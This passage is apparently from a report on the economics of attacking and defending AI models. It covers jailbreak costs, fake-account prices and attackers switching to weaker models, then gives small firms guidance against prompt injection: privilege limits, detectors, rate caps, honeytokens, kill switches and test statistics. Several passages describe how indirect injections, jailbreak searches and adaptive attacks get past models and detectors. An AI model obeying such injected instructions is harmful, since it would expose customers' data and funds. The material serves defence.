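An attacker only has to use the working method that takes the least computation, so an average over several methods can be misleading. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family with a version that had received extra safety training. The training raised the computation needed to succeed on half of the requests by 43% when another model rewrote the prompt, but by only 16% when the attack used templates, the method that needed the least computation. A modern graphics processor can do that much arithmetic in about a second, so neither increase would deter anyone.

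### What an account costs

Platforms often ask new users to enter a code sent to their phone, to stop one person from opening thousands of accounts. Criminals can pay to get around this check. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues followed 27 merchants who sold fake Twitter accounts. Over ten months, prices ranged from one to twenty cents per account, with a median of four cents.

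A second study by Thomas and others, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), examined Google accounts that had passed a phone check. Sellers had started getting numbers from free internet telephone services, and account prices fell by 30% to 40%. Prices stayed low until Google penalised verifications from the phone carriers that criminals abused most. A platform's decisions can therefore affect what attackers pay.

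*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks daily what sellers charge for a phone verification on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* gives average prices of eight US cents for Facebook, ten for X and Instagram, eleven for TikTok and LinkedIn, and twelve for Amazon. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

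Prices depend partly on national rules. According to the University of Cambridge, a verification for the United States or the United Kingdom costs almost as little as one for Russia. Verifications for Japan and Australia are expensive because of the price of SIM cards and rules that require photo identification.

These are prices for the phone check alone, and accounts with a good reputation cost much more. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a website offering trusted Google advertising accounts for between £5 and €300. DomainTools sells security services, and buyers may not pay the advertised prices. But the price difference suggests that a platform can raise attackers' costs by giving new accounts few privileges. If an attack requires a €300 account that lasts for ten tries, the account alone costs €30 per try.

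### When a single success is a catastrophe

Some attacks will succeed even when defences make them harder. If a thousand people each try once against a defence that fails 0.1% of the time, one of them will succeed on average. That would be an excellent result for a spam filter, but it may be intolerable if the one success helps somebody build a biological weapon.

Someone who wants to kill people isn't looking for a profit, so they won't be deterred by an attack that costs more than it earns. They stop only if they lack the money or time, and many people can spare $700 or seven hours.

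The AI Security Institute gives a more modest reason to make attacks harder even when some still succeed. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay the point at which dangerous help becomes cheap and easy to get, which gives governments and other institutions time to prepare.

Delaying an attack is valuable, but it doesn't make the attack's eventual success acceptable. Where one success could be catastrophic, making attacks harder doesn't justify releasing a model or connecting it to something dangerous. The firm then needs a different kind of protection, such as a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. The Institute has seen early evidence that developers can produce such a model by removing certain material from the training data, though it is unclear how well this works in practice.

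### Attackers with large budgets

A state that wants secrets or influence can spend far more on an attack than it could earn from it, and so can a company that pays criminals to spy on a competitor. To either, even the $14,000 in FAR.AI's estimate would be a small expense.

Even a state has a limited number of experts. At $700 each, separate attacks on 10,000 people would cost $7 million and take about 70,000 hours, or 35 years of full-time work for one expert. Every attempt also risks revealing the method to defenders. Making each attack slower and more expensive therefore limits how many people a state can attack, which benefits most users.

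Raising the cost of an attack doesn't protect a diplomat or a chief executive, because the attacker will pay whatever it costs. These users need fixed limits on what an assistant can read and send, which hold no matter how much someone spends on deceiving the model.

### Attackers who move to a weaker target

FAR.AI points out that someone refused by one model will probably try another. Breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol may cost more than $14,000, but an attacker who can get the same answer from Grok 4.5 pays only $58. In that case, the stronger models' safeguards protect their developers' reputations but do little for anyone else.

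This objection applies to some attacks more than others. A jailbreaker wants information and may not care which model provides it. An attacker who uses indirect prompt injection wants something from the victim, and has to manipulate whichever assistant that person uses. If Gemini becomes harder to manipulate, attackers may turn to the users of another assistant, but Gemini's users are safer.

Even attackers who rely on jailbreaks lose something by switching to a less protected model if it is also less capable. The Institute's report puts openly available models four to eight months behind the leading commercial ones. Anyone can download such a model and cheaply remove its refusals, and its developer can't repair the copies. Safeguards on a leading model may therefore keep a new ability from attackers for some months, if every other leading model has safeguards too.

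Stronger defences are still worthwhile if they push attackers to other firms' models, because they protect the firm's own users. But society gains much less unless the weakest firms improve. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard made up of defences that some developers already use. A newer version of a model doesn't necessarily come closer to that standard. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model had as many or more in the other four fields.

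### AI makes attacks cheaper

An estimate of an attacker's costs can go out of date quickly. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network that took five months to build. The Institute had expected no model released that year to succeed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Astra's fastest attempt cost about $50, and a typical one cost $168.

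The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that the network had no human defenders and that the Institute tested the models without their usual safeguards. The test also involved breaking into computers, not manipulating another model. But developing a jailbreak involves similar trial and error by an expert, so the price of developing one will probably fall as well. The Institute sees no evidence that progress in this field is slowing.

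By this formula, when a success costs $110, AI would help the attacker more by finding better attacks than by making each try cheaper. Reducing the cost of a try from one cent to a tenth of a cent lowers the total only to $101, because the attacker still has to buy accounts. Finding better attacks that raise the chance of success from 0.1% to 1% lowers the total to $11.

Reusable attacks are more exposed. If the injection cost $500 to develop instead of $5,000, the attacker would still profit even if it were blocked after 200,000 messages. AI also weakens Florêncio and Herley's argument, since a language model could research a million people and write each a personal message for much less than a human would charge.

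Defenders can use the same tools to find weaknesses and retrain their models sooner. It isn't clear which side gains more. This objection limits the argument because every cost estimate soon goes out of date, so a firm that relies on one should repeat the measurement with each new generation of models. Engadget reports that the National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

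### The cost to ordinary users

Defences also take up honest users' time. Specialists interviewed for a report published by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, say account checks can greatly reduce the risk of unauthorised access but may add friction for legitimate users. A criminal pays about ten cents to get around a phone check. If the check takes a minute, it uses more than ten cents' worth of time for anyone who values their time at over $6 an hour. The check is still worthwhile if the platform bans abusive accounts quickly, because the criminal has to pay again after every ban, while the honest user completes the check only once.

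A platform can also place stricter limits on suspicious accounts. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so that other users can still get help with legitimate work. Some flagged users will be innocent, and security researchers seem especially likely to be flagged by mistake. OpenAI also says that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. If the company's own assessment is right, making a model safer doesn't always make it less helpful.

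Defending a model against attacks can also make it less accurate. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris work out when the protection is worth the lost accuracy. They compare an ordinary model with a robust one, which is trained to resist attacks but makes more mistakes on normal inputs. For simplicity, they assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model's error rate is no higher on attacks than on normal inputs.

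Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, q the share of inputs that are attacks, and r the cost of being fooled by an attack divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake. Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is worthwhile if the accuracy it loses is less than

q · r · A / (1 − q + q · r)

If a model is 95% accurate, attacks make up 1% of inputs, and a successful attack does as much damage as an ordinary mistake, a robust model can lose up to 0.95 percentage points of accuracy and still be worthwhile. If an attack does ten times as much damage, the limit rises to 8.7 points. In an example from Raff and colleagues, a borrower who received a loan by mistake may pay it back, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad.

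If attacks make up only 0.01% of inputs, the acceptable loss falls to about 0.1 points, even when each attack does ten times the damage. Raff and colleagues therefore advise most companies to change the surrounding system rather than build robust models. Large platforms attract far more attacks, so they can justify more friction. Even for them, a defence isn't worth having if it does more harm to honest users than the attacks would have done, however difficult it makes attacking.

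## What a smaller organisation can copy

A smaller firm can't afford everything that Google or Microsoft does, and may not need to. Some firms only use models that strangers can't reach, such as one that forecasts sales from the firm's own records. These need less protection than a model that reads messages from the public or acts for the firm. Many of the most useful measures are ordinary software settings that a small team can change in a few days.

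### Whether to defend a model at all

Raff and colleagues advise most companies against training models to resist attacks, partly because doing so can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. They make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, firms that supply models to other businesses, and firms such as banks whose systems offer an attacker a large reward. They advise these organisations to list their models, identify plausible attacks, and strengthen the models most at risk.

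Smaller organisations can usually get more protection by changing the system around the model than by making the model more robust. Raff and colleagues describe a Chinese government tax system that used face recognition to validate invoices. Fraudsters passed the check with stolen photographs and deepfakes, and obtained $77 million. The researchers recommend registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key to sign with, though a more robust face model might have helped. In the eight cases of this kind they looked at, robust training seemed most useful where attackers had already stolen data or could take apart a copy of the model, as with antivirus software on a home computer.

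The researchers also rate the main types of attack by how realistic they are for an average company. They consider evasion realistic only when the attacker doesn't know everything about the model, because anyone with full access to it probably has easier ways to do harm. They call poisoning unrealistic. These ratings rest on their own judgement, and the one for poisoning looks too confident given the fake telemetry that Microsoft received. Poisoning is more plausible for a small firm that collects and labels its own data. Such a firm can attach a digital signature to each example and its label, which reveals any later change to either.

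The paper doesn't cover prompt injection, which requires no mathematical skill and can cost almost nothing to try, so a small firm that connects a language model to its customer records can't assume that attacks will be rare. It also can't retrain a commercial language model to resist them, so the advice to change the surrounding system still applies.

Sometimes the best change is to leave the model out. David C writes that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security can't tolerate the risk that remains after other measures. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with British, American, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate likewise tells organisations to consider lower-risk alternatives. For example, a customer tracking a parcel may only need a button that shows its location.

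Ordinary security comes first, because an attacker who can guess an employee's password doesn't need to deceive an AI assistant. A UK government letter to business leaders says most successful cyberattacks exploit simple weaknesses, such as old software, weak passwords and missing backups.

### What practitioners know about these attacks

Few companies seem well prepared. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 study of 28 companies in 11 industries, of which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises several other studies. In interviews at small companies, some practitioners took attacks on models seriously, while others didn't know about them or weren't concerned, and many confused them with ordinary security problems. Another study, of 72 participants,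 found that awareness was low because developers prioritised a working product over security.

Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals. Concern about attacks on models was associated with education or work experience in security, but not with a background in machine learning. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and partly recruited at a security conference. One of the two comparisons for machine learning also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

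The person who built a firm's assistant may not know how to attack it. If nobody on the staff has a security background, the developer needs some training before designing the defences. Kakkad and colleagues built two practice contests in which students attack a model, and found that the format held the students' interest. Staff who answer customers need training too. *Cyber roundup*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, recommends scenarios based on each person's job.

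### List what the system reads, reaches and can do

The first step is to list everything the assistant reads, every system it can reach and every action it can take. Without this list, a firm can easily protect the chat window and overlook another route for attacks. For instance, an online shop's assistant may read the delivery notes that customers type at checkout, which strangers also write.

For each entry, the firm should write down the worst result an attack could have. David C suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to the assistant's tools. If the assistant can search all customer records, the worst result is that a stranger can search them too. This is more useful than guessing how likely the model is to obey an injection, because the firm can reduce the harm without knowing that probability.

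The list should include passwords, access keys and signed-in sessions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counts all of these towards the damage an agent could do. Its interim advice, published in August 2026, recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the credentials its task requires, preferably short-lived ones. If the assistant shared an administrator account with employees, it would be hard to tell afterwards which of them had deleted a file.

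### Remove one of three abilities

With the list, a smaller organisation can apply Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which limits an unsupervised agent to two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating outside. The limit applies within each session and is meant to remain in place until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

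Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that reads strangers' messages, has access to the whole inbox and can send replies. The developer can stop a prompt injection from making the assistant forward the inbox by letting it read email only from trusted senders, denying it access to private data, or letting it write only to trusted recipients. If it has to write to anyone else, a person can approve each draft.

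Different products can give up different abilities. In another of Meta's examples, a travel assistant reads the web and holds the user's private details, so a person confirms every booking and payment, and the assistant can't open web addresses it has composed itself. A research assistant that fills in forms on unknown websites runs in an isolated browser without the user's saved sessions. A coding agent can change a company's internal systems without asking for approval, but it reads only material from known authors.

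An agent's abilities can also change partway through a task. The agent might start by browsing the web without access to private data, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files. The connection has to stay off after that, because instructions from a web page could still be in the agent's context and make it send the files out.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent careless approvals or false answers. An agent with only two of the abilities can also still do harm. One without access to private data could post something abusive under the firm's name, and a thief could be using a trusted sender's email account.

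Support assistants seem to break the rule by design, because they read strangers' messages, look up orders and reply. David C passes on a helpful principle from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If a customer is signed in, the assistant can see only that customer's orders, so someone who completely deceives it learns only what they could have read on their own account page.

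The firm has to restrict lookups to the current customer in the database query. The website should supply the customer's number from the signed-in session, so that the model cannot choose a different one. If the restriction were only an instruction to the model, an attacker could try to override it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there, or for whom.

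### Choose a model, clean its input and add a detector

The choice of model comes next, and it can matter more than any filter a small firm could build. In the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the success rate per attempt was 17 times as high against the easiest model to manipulate as against the hardest. The firm should look for test results on the kind of attack it faces. For an assistant that reads email, that means indirect prompt injection. A support assistant's main attackers are its own users, who can keep rephrasing a request, so tests that span several messages are more relevant. The firm should also stay on the exact version it chose if the supplier allows it, since a new one may behave differently.

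Cleaning the input takes little work because most programming languages include Unicode normalisation. It helps a language model less than it helps a spam filter, since a capable model can often read disguised words anyway. Removing invisible characters is still worthwhile because it prevents the model from receiving text that an employee reading the conversation later can't see.

A ready-made detection model can then check the cleaned text. David C advises against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also warns about any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and recommends suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk. The limits on access come before the detector because they still apply when it misses an attack.

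### Limit tries and require confirmation

A daily cap on each customer's messages is an inexpensive defence, because an attacker's chance of success grows with the number of tries. Few genuine customers would notice a cap of 50. The firm should also cap its monthly spending on the model so that a flood of automated messages can't run up a large bill.

A cap on each account does little if new accounts are free. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists measures that the NCSC recommended in November 2026 against software agents that attack websites automatically. They include limits for each account and session, slower sign-up for people using disposable email addresses, and error messages that reveal nothing useful to an attacker. The NCSC's guidance is about defending websites and servers, but the same measures slow down someone searching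 for a working jailbreak.

The NCSC also suggests planting "honeytokens", items that no legitimate user would access. A shop could add an invented customer to its database and raise an alarm if the assistant retrieves that record. This takes about an hour to set up and should produce almost no false alarms.

Costly actions need a person's approval, and in a support chat that person should be an employee. Gemini can ask its user to confirm an action because the attacker is normally someone else, but a shop's customer may be the attacker and would approve their own refund. OWASP also recommends human approval for high-risk actions, along with minimal privileges and regular attack tests.

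The firm can set a fixed limit within which small refunds don't need its approval. Suppose the software automatically pays refunds of up to $20, once per customer each quarter. An attacker with ten accounts can then get at most $200 a quarter, however well they manipulate the model. Each account also needs a real purchase to refund.

### Keep a set of attacks, a record and an off switch

A firm needs its own test attacks because published results describe the model without the firm's instructions, data and tools. The tests should cover every route on the list, such as chat messages, attachments and delivery notes. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a free taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which helps staff find missing types. Some tests should run over several messages, and some should be harmless requests that resemble attacks, to measure false alarms. Before testing, staff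 should check the supplier's terms, since an automated system may otherwise suspend the firm's account for abuse. They should rerun the whole set whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change.

The firm also needs logs. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal it before it succeeds. The logs will contain customers' personal data, so the firm has to delete them after a set time and restrict who can read them.

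Finally, one named person needs the authority to switch the assistant off. Quinn reports that the agencies' joint guidance calls for a human accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and for the access it has. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the NCSC's August advice adds that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. In the same article, Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx compares an agent to a new user who works nights and weekends, and says somebody must be able to stop it "without a meeting".

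The switch that turns off an AI assistant should cancel its credentials and cut its network access as well as hide the chat window, because the assistant may otherwise keep working through a queue of emails. A deputy has to be able to use the switch when the person responsible for it is on holiday, and customers need another way to reach the firm while the assistant is off.

### Ready-made tools

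Several large firms give away or rent out some of the tools they use to defend their models. These tools do different jobs, and two of those below do not detect attacks. The prices are those the cloud providers listed in 2025 and may have changed.

| Tool | What it does | Licence or price |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaFirewall (Meta) | Coordinates several checks around an agent, including Prompt Guard, which looks for injections and jailbreaks | Open source, with Meta's own licence for the models |
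| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Judges text against a policy that the firm writes | Apache 2.0, free for commercial use |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Classifies harmful content, such as harassment and hate speech | Google's Gemma terms, which restrict some uses |
| RETVec (Google) | Encodes text so that a classifier tolerates misspelling | Apache 2.0 |
| PyRIT (Microsoft) | Attacks a system in order to test it | MIT, free for commercial use |
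| Prompt Shields (Microsoft Azure) | Looks for jailbreaks in prompts and injections in documents | About $0.38 per 1,000 records of up to 1,000 characters |
| Model Armor (Google Cloud) | Looks for injections, jailbreaks, harmful content, malicious links and sensitive data | 2 million tokens a month free, then $0.10 per million |
| Guardrails (Amazon Bedrock) | Looks for prompt attacks and harmful content, with other filters at extra cost | $0.15 per 1,000 units of up to 1,000 characters |

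Prompt Guard and the three hosted services are the most relevant tools for a support assistant. ShieldGemma would not flag a polite request for an undeserved refund. gpt-oss-safeguard is the most adaptable of the open tools because a firm could write its policy to forbid attempts to get one. However, OpenAI has said that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform it. RETVec is useful only to a firm that trains its own text classifier.

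Tools with a free licence still cost money to run. Prompt Guard has fewer than 100 million parameters and can run on an ordinary processor, but the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard has about 20 billion and in practice needs a graphics processor. At $1 an hour, renting one would cost about $720 a month. That would buy almost 1.9 million checks from the most expensive of the hosted services, so a firm with little traffic will usually pay less for a hosted service.

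Independent tests suggest that detectors offer limited protection. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences, including Prompt Guard and Model Armor, and their adaptive attacks got past both of these more than 90% of the time. That is a good reason never to rely on a detector alone to protect the customer database. But the researchers had far more skill and patience than most people who try to trick a shop's assistant, and a detector can still help against crude, widely shared attacks.

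Sellers' accuracy figures are hard to compare because each seller chooses its own test data. A firm can compare two services more fairly by running both on the same few thousand old conversations and the same set of attacks. It should first set both to flag the same share of harmless messages, then count how many attacks each one flags. Otherwise, the stricter service will look better because it blocks more.

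### What a small firm cannot copy, and what it can rent

A smaller organisation cannot copy defences that depend on scale. If its assistant handles 20,000 conversations a month and 0.1% of them are attacks, it sees 20 attacks a month, far too few to train a detection model. It can instead use a larger supplier's hosted detector, which draws on the attacks that supplier has seen, though most of those will have targeted other kinds of product.

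Small firms also lack the long account histories that help platforms recognise abuse, but purchase records can partly replace them. A shop can let anyone ask about opening hours but reserve the order tools for customers who have already paid for something. An attacker with many cheap accounts would then have to buy something with each one to use those tools.

A firm that rents a closed model can't use probes, because the supplier doesn't reveal the model's activations. The firm could instead run an open model and train a probe on its activations. It would then need labelled attacks, suitable hardware and someone to maintain the model and the probe, which is hard to justify for a single assistant.

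A standing red team like Microsoft's is also too expensive, but a firm can hire testers for a few days. Professional Security reports that CREST, a non-profit body for the security industry, has launched an accreditation for companies that test systems built on language models. The accreditation should help buyers who can't judge a tester's skill. The buyer still has to make sure the test covers the assistant's real tools and data, since testing the model alone would repeat published work.

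Smaller organisations can get some help for free. NCSC New Zealand (2026) worked with Australian partners on a guide for small businesses that use products such as ChatGPT and Copilot. The UK government letter also points firms to the UK NCSC's free advice and its Early Warning service. These resources mostly cover general security and won't show whether a particular assistant follows instructions from strangers.

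Relying on suppliers has drawbacks besides their fees. The supplier may change a detector without notice, so a firm that relies on it has to repeat its tests regularly. Customers' messages go to another company, so the firm may need a contract and a change to its privacy notice. If the same supplier provides both the model and the detector, the two may share weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* lists understanding such dependencies among the NCSC's recommendations.

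The organisation needs to decide in advance what its software does when the detector is unavailable. The software can let messages through unchecked or send them to an employee. If the detector is unavailable 0.1% of the time, that affects about 20 of the 20,000 conversations in an average month. With so few, sending them to an employee is clearly better, though a platform with a billion users couldn't do that as easily.

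### A worked example

A hypothetical firm with 20 employees sells furniture online. Its support assistant handles 20,000 conversations a month, looks up orders and can issue refunds. The firm has one developer who knows the system, and a day of staff time costs it $500. The times below are rough estimates.

| When | Step | Staff days |
|---|---|---|
| First week | List what the assistant reads, reaches and can do | 0.5 |
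| First week | Restrict it to the signed-in customer's own orders | 2 |
| First week | Send refunds above $20 to an employee | 1 |
| First week | Cap messages and monthly spending, and turn on logging | 1 |
| First week | Name who switches it off, and try the switch | 0.5 |
| First quarter | Compare models and fix the version | 1 |
| First quarter | Clean the input | 1 |
| First quarter | Try two detectors and connect one | 4 |
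| First quarter | Write and run 100 test attacks | 4 |
| First quarter | Review the detector's alarms, a quarter of a day each week | 3 |
| First quarter | Read 300 conversations chosen at random | 1 |
| First quarter | Train the support staff | 1 |

The work costs $2,500 for five days in the first week and $7,500 for 15 days over the rest of the quarter. The first week's work probably prevents more harm because it removes the worst outcomes, such as one successful manipulation exposing every customer's address. After that week, an attacker could still get a small refund, a foolish promise or some free use of the model.

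Detection costs little by comparison. If each conversation contains six customer messages of up to 1,000 characters, the firm needs 120,000 checks a month. At the 2025 prices, Microsoft would charge about $46, Amazon $18 and Google $3. Checking the assistant's replies as well would roughly double these amounts.

False alarms can cost much more than the service. A detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of messages produces about 600 false alarms a month. At three minutes each, an employee would spend 30 hours reviewing them, which costs about $2,000. The quarter of a day each week in the table is enough to review only about 150 alarms a month, so the firm needs a detector that flags no more than about one in 800 harmless messages. It should choose between the services by their false alarm rates, since the difference between $3 and $46 is unimportant by comparison.

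Approving refunds takes time too. If 400 customers a month ask for more than $20 and each request takes two minutes, the work takes about 13 hours a month and costs roughly $900. The firm might raise the automatic limit to $50 if it can accept the larger possible loss.

Whether the full $10,000 is justified depends on what the firm could lose. If a leak of its customer data would cost $200,000, the programme breaks even if it reduces the chance of a leak by five percentage points. The first week costs $2,500 and breaks even at 1.25 points. A firm whose assistant can't reach any private data might reasonably stop after the first week and spend the rest of the money on ordinary security.

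An outside test could wait. Five days at $1,500 a day would cost $7,500, almost as much as everything else combined, and the testers would probably spend some of that time finding problems that the firm could have found alone. The test makes more sense before the firm gives the assistant a new power, such as paying large refunds without approval. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly recommends introducing agents in steps and starting with low-risk tasks.

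### What 100 failed attacks show

If none of the firm's 100 test attacks succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. At a true rate of 3%, 100 independent attacks would all fail about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). At the usual 95% confidence level, the firm can therefore rule out only rates above about 3%. When no attack succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of this limit.

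| Tests without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If 20 of the firm's monthly conversations are attacks, a 3% success rate would mean about seven successful attacks a year. That may be acceptable if each costs the firm at most $20, but it would be far too many if each exposed the whole customer database. In that case, the firm would need to run about 1,000 tests without a successful attack before it could reasonably expect fewer than one a year.

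Adding tests helps only if they differ, since a hundred rewordings of one trick may give little more information than a single test. The 3% figure applies only to attacks like those in the set, drawn in similar proportions. If every test is a single message in English, the result doesn't cover an attack in Polish or one spread over ten messages. It also doesn't cover adaptive attacks. The result is out of date once there is a new version of the model.

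The same calculation applies to the 300 randomly chosen conversations that the firm reads, an audit that Raff and colleagues recommend to every company. If none of them contains an attack, attacks probably make up less than 1% of the traffic. For this firm, that could still mean up to 200 attacks a month. The person reading them will also miss any attack that looks like an ordinary conversation, so the audit can't replace the limits on what the assistant may do.
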